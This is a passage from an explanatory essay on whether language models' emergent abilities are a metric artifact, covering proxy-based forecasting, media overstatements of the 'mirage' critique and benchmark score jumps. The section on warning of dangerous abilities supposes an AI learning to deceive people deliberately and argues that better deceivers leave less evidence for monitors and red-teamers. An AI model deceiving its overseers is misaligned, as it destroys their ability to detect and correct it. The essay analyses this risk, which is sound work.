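Patel and colleagues made forecasts over a longer range in 2026. Instead of asking a model to solve a problem, they let it read a solution written by an expert, in practice usually a stronger model, and recorded its predictions at every token. One measure was whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most probable. Others included the loss, the expert token's rank, and the entropy, or how widely the model spread its probability. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gave 80 proxy metrics:

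$$\text{proxy} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where $m_t$ is the measure at token $t$ and $w_t$ is its weight.

For the test, Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B to forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. They chose a proxy for each benchmark by fitting curves to the first half of these early checkpoints and checking the curves against the second half. They did not use the final result to choose the proxies, so the objection about hindsight largely does not apply to this experiment.

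The proxy forecasts missed the final accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss on general web text and 5.5 for forecasts from compute alone. On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early checkpoints well, but the proxy forecast was off by 0.3 points, the loss forecast by 9.4 and the compute forecast by 10.5. A good fit to smooth data therefore did not guarantee a good forecast, even within a single training run.

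On five of the ten benchmarks, the loss or compute gave a better forecast than the proxies, and nobody could have known beforehand which method to trust for each one. Patel and colleagues describe the proxies as comparable on those five, but on OpenBookQA, a science test, the proxy forecast was off by 6.9 points while the compute forecast was almost exact. On ARC Easy, the errors were 4.9 points for the proxy and 0.1 for the loss.

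The selected proxies also do not fit the mirage paper's advice to use continuous metrics. On nine of the ten benchmarks, the best proxy measured whether the expert's token ranked among the top k, with k between one and five. This measure is either 0 or 1 at any single token, so it changes gradually only when averaged over many tokens. Per-token loss, which is continuous, was among the 80 metrics, but the procedure did not select it for any benchmark. Giving partial credit at many points in a solution seems to have mattered more than using a continuous measure at each point.

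For harder problems, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, the evidence does not meet the LessWrong criterion. Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxies over about four times the compute, with an average error of 3 percent of each proxy's range during training, but they did not forecast accuracy on these problems. In a separate set of checkpoints, from training after the main run, the proxies and accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.84. That is encouraging, but a correlation does not give the proxy level at which a model begins to solve the problems.

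No single proxy worked best across tasks, and all these forecasts came from one model and its further-trained version. The original claim about emergence is based on comparing models of different sizes, and no one has tested whether the proxies' curves hold across sizes.

### Why outsiders cannot repeat the test at the frontier

Testing predictability across model sizes requires several smaller models trained in the same way as the large one, their sizes or training compute, and usually the probabilities they assign to given text. Patel and colleagues chose OLMo because its developers publish checkpoints from throughout training. Developers of the leading commercial models mostly publish neither sizes nor compute, so Quanta could say only that GPT-4 "reportedly" has 1.75 trillion parameters. These developers' services also seldom give outsiders the full probabilities.

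Repeated sampling requires only a model's text output, so outsiders can apply PassUntil to a commercial model. This can be expensive, since at 100,000 attempts per item, a test of 100 very hard items could require 10 million answers from each model. And without a comparable series of smaller models, outsiders would have one accurate measurement but no scaling curve to extrapolate.

Wei notes that OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But as Hu and colleagues point out, OpenAI did not disclose how it forecast task performance. OpenAI also acknowledged that it still could not predict some abilities. Developers could let others check such claims by publishing the metric, formula and forecast before training a model and the score afterwards, including when the forecast failed.

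## What the critique is wrongly taken to show

Journalists, politicians and researchers, including those who wrote the mirage paper, have concluded more from the metric-artifact critique than its evidence supports. Some defenders of emergent abilities have overstated their case just as much.

### From "some" to "none"

The simplest overreading of the critique is that language models have no emergent abilities. The mirage paper's title is a question, but Stanford HAI headlined its article "AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage". In March 2026, a presenter at a Stanford reading group put "Is this real?" on a slide and gave Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's answer as "no". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: An Explainer*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the US House Science Committee wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had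 debunked Wei and colleagues' paper. The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* was more careful, reporting only that the abilities "may be" more mirage than real phenomenon.

Schaeffer and colleagues encouraged the strong reading. Schaeffer told HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the preprint, they end the caption of their main diagram by concluding that researchers' choices create emergent abilities. In the published version, they conclude only that the choice of metric can explain why such abilities are observed, without any fundamental change in the models. The second claim is much weaker, because it doesn't rule out that the models did change fundamentally.

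By September 2024, Schaeffer sounded less certain. In *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), an interview published by the AI company Imbue, he said that "the jury is definitely still out" and that models might have emergent abilities after all.

The claim that there are no emergent abilities also depends on what "emergent" means. CSET's explainer points out that Wei and colleagues' one-sentence definition does not mention suddenness, although they clearly intended it. Read literally, it covers any ability that large models have and small ones lack, however gradually it developed. The critique disputes that abilities appear suddenly, not that large models have abilities small ones lack.

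### What large models can do

Quanta Magazine reported that nobody, including the Stanford researchers, disputes that large models complete tasks that small ones can't. A reader could easily conclude the opposite from HAI's article. Its subheading says that large language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts", and Schaeffer says in the article that there is no evidence that they are. The Stanford experiments compared models of different sizes, never a model with its components, so they did not test whether a model is greater than the sum of its parts.

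An example from the computer scientist Andrew Ng shows how a model can improve gradually and still gain a new ability. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a 2024 newsletter, he describes a "combination lock" that opens only if a model gets ten independent digits right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 percent in a smaller model to 90 percent in a larger one, the chance of opening the lock rises from 0.1 percent to 35 percent. The smaller model gets each digit right more often than chance, but it almost never opens the lock.

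### Twenty-nine metrics or thirty-nine

According to HAI, the researchers examined 29 metrics, and 25 of them showed "continuous, linear growth" in ability with model size. This sounds as if they had explained every reported jump. The total should be 39, because both versions of the paper give that number and name every metric in a graph. Emergent abilities on Wei's list appeared under four of these metrics, which leaves 35 under which none appeared.

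Saying that scores on those metrics grow linearly is a bigger mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues found no sign of emergence under them, but a score that stayed flat, fell or fluctuated would also show no emergence. Judging by their names, at least eight of the 39 metrics measure social bias or fairness, so a rising score on those would not mean growing ability.

Schaeffer also told HAI that the four metrics with emergence were all "sharp, deforming, non-continuous". The paper claims only that many of the five metrics flagged by its automatic search are nonlinear or discontinuous. Harsh metrics also don't always produce a jump. Besides exact match, multiple-choice accuracy and ROUGE-L-Sum, the graph lists four metrics with "accuracy" or "acc" in their names. At most two of these can be among the five, so at least two showed no emergence.

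Miranda extended the explanation to single-token answers in an April 2024 interview with AIhub. He noted that the probability of getting one token right is $e^{-\text{loss}}$ and concluded that the exponential should produce sharp jumps even for one token. But the exponential cannot do that alone, because the probability can never change by more than the loss does. When the loss falls by 0.35, from 0.70 to 0.35, the probability rises by only 0.20, from 0.50 to 0.70. With sampled answers, a jump in average accuracy on one-token questions therefore requires a jump in the loss. Miranda is right that accuracy on a single answer is a step function, but this creates a jump in the average only when many questions cross a threshold together, as they can under greedy decoding or multiple-choice scoring.

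Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar objection in Quanta. He praised the paper's treatment of multistep tasks but said that jumps remained in the literature even for one-step predictions and continuous metrics, so "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage."

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the metrics underlying particular abilities as if they followed the same regular trend as the loss on general text. Nobody can know whether they do without measuring the loss on each task.

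### Fair metrics

HAI also describes the continuous metrics as measuring small and large models "more fairly", which implies that they are the correct ones. In the published paper, Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that continuous metrics are probably better for accurate forecasts of scaling, and they advise researchers who prefer threshold metrics to use enough test data. A user who needs the whole answer to be correct has good reason to prefer a threshold metric.

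Miranda defends partial credit by comparing models to pupils. A pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, he says, because nobody concludes from one mistake that the pupil can't do mathematics. The comparison is fair if the aim is to find out what a model has learned. But a teacher gives those marks after reading the working, which edit distance doesn't measure. For 48 + 76 = 124, the output 114, which looks like a forgotten carry, and the output 154, which could be a random slip, are both one edit from the correct answer if each digit is a token.

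His own advice is more balanced than HAI's account. He wants people to know which metric matters for their purpose and what its drawbacks are, then look for a less sharp metric that stays close to that purpose. By this advice, no single metric is correct for every question.

### Warning of dangerous abilities

Ng uses the mirage paper to argue that harmful abilities will grow gradually. If AI ever learns to deceive people deliberately, he expects to "see it coming from far away and have plenty of time to stop it". HAI titled the last section of its article "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" and told readers not to worry about stumbling onto such a system.

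The paper tested arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, for which the correct answers were known. Smooth progress does not guarantee early warning of a dangerous ability. Researchers would need a measure that tracks the ability in models too weak to have it, and then they would have to extrapolate correctly.

CSET illustrates the problem with an experiment by the research organisation RAND. Groups of researchers devised plans for biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without, and planning and scoring took hundreds of hours. The models of the time did not seem to help. CSET doubts that anyone could easily find a continuous metric to predict when a future model would help. Even this direct test took almost a year from GPT-4's release to develop and run, and people were already using the model in the meantime.

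Simple techniques can also improve a model after training. CSET gives the example of asking a model to reason step by step, which can greatly improve its performance at mathematics without increasing its scale. A forecast based only on the size of the next model would not account for such gains.

Even if models improve gradually with size, performance can jump from one release to the next. In Ng's lock example, a model with a probability of 0.7 per digit would open the lock about 3 percent of the time, which would give some warning. But if the developer goes straight from 0.5 to 0.9 without testing a model in between, the success rate rises from 0.1 percent to 35 percent in a single release.

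Ng's examples are better evidence that AI progress is gradual than that gradual progress gives warning. He notes that the public was surprised when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, although AI had been getting better at Go for many years. Gradual progress therefore gives no warning to people who aren't following it. He also recalls that his five-year-old daughter got her little brother to mislead him during hide-and-seek, but he overheard her whispering. A more skilful deceiver would leave less to overhear, so there may be less evidence of deception as the ability to deceive improves.

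Ng makes his confidence conditional on continued monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. His argument depends heavily on that condition, and the mirage paper provides no evidence that current tests meet it.

The Stanford researchers tested four-digit addition, and they rescored answers already collected from all four models, including the largest. Even CSET, which is careful in its claims about the future, overstates this result when it says that per-digit scores allowed them to directly predict the sudden change in three-digit addition.

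### Understanding and reasoning

The critique does not settle whether models understand or reason, although the phrase "sum of their parts" can also suggest that it does. It concerns how scores change with scale, not how a model finds its answers. Suppose one model adds by carrying digits and another relies on memorised patterns, and both get each digit right with a probability of 0.95. If the errors are independent, both get 81 percent of four-digit answers exactly right. Researchers would need other evidence to tell the models apart, such as tests on unusually long sums or an analysis of the networks.

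One can accept the critique and hold either view. Ng assumes that AI's ability to reason is growing and uses the critique only to argue about the pace. Lu and colleagues, whom Havlík quotes, deny that the reported abilities are truly emergent, but on different grounds. They attribute the abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. This claim is about what produces the abilities, so a smooth scaling curve would neither confirm nor refute it.

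Miranda observes that the choice of task and metric implicitly defines what people mean by an ability, or even by intelligence, which is a good reason to choose both carefully. But two models can have the same ability by this definition and still produce their answers in different ways.

### One threshold as a refutation

Opponents of the critique sometimes treat a single counterexample as decisive. Havlík counters the critique with Du and colleagues' conclusion that continuous metrics "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* claims evidence, from a small model trained on Shakespeare, of "a genuine reorganization rather than a metric artifact".

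Whether one counterexample refutes the critique depends on which version is meant. In the preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues blamed the metric for probably all the reported emergent abilities, so one well-established exception on Wei's list, such as MMLU, would refute their claim. A new transition in a Shakespeare model would not, because that model was never on the list. In the published version, they blamed the metric for only some abilities, so a real threshold on MMLU would not refute their claim, since the jump in four-digit addition could still be an artifact.

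The phase-transition paper also misdescribes the experiments it responds to. It says Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results using measures such as cross-entropy, another name for the loss, and found mostly smooth scaling laws. For language models, they used edit distance and the Brier score, and did not report the loss on the tasks. A sudden drop in the loss would therefore contradict an assumption of the critique, not one of its measurements.

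Berti and colleagues adopt Krakauer and colleagues' standard, which requires evidence of an internal mechanism. They note that most of the 137 abilities in the original catalogue have not been tested against it. A threshold on one benchmark is not evidence of a threshold on the others.

### Leaps as mathematics

In a March 2026 column in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, Lawrence K Woods, chairman of the Solara Collective, argues that AI improves in jumps rather than gradually. He says this is "the maths", not a metaphor. His evidence is the scaling laws of 2020, which he describes as smooth curves that continue "until new abilities appear".

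The scaling laws contain no such turning point. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the loss falls by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in parameters, whatever the starting size. The evidence for jumps came from separate tests of particular abilities, and researchers dispute whether those jumps are real.

Some thresholds can be derived mathematically. Miranda gives the example of the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, which physicists can calculate from how many neutrons each split atom releases and how many escape. The scaling laws for language models provide no comparable way to calculate the model size at which an ability appears.

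Woods also cites the growth of the world's AI computing capacity, which multiplies by about 3.3 each year. This growth is fast but steady, at roughly 10 percent a month. His advice to review AI capabilities every quarter makes sense for rapid, smooth growth too.

A *60 Minutes* voiceover quoted by CSET exaggerated in another way, claiming that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills". An ability that surprises a model's developers still comes from the training they set up, and no scientific definition of emergence requires a model to teach itself.

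### A fast-rising benchmark record

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the leading models when the benchmark was released in March, scored 0.5 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions for comparing developers, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

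A graph of this rise from almost nothing would look like the 2022 curves, but it would plot scores against dates instead of model size, and the two scores come from different companies' models. The dispute over the mirage paper is about what happens as models within one family get larger.

The highest published score can jump even if scores within each model family rise steadily. Suppose one company's four models score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 percent in order of size, while another's score 15, 30, 45 and 60 percent. Both families improve in even steps, but if the second company publishes only its largest model, the record goes from 0.5 to 60 percent.

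The software around a model also affects its score. On the same day, the foundation also tested Astra with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the text it has available while it works. Astra scored 99.9 percent with this software, 37 points higher than without it.

To find out whether this ability is emergent, OpenAI would have to test smaller models trained the same way as Astra, under the same conditions, and publish their sizes and scores. Researchers would also have to score those models' actions in a second way to check whether the metric had created any jump.
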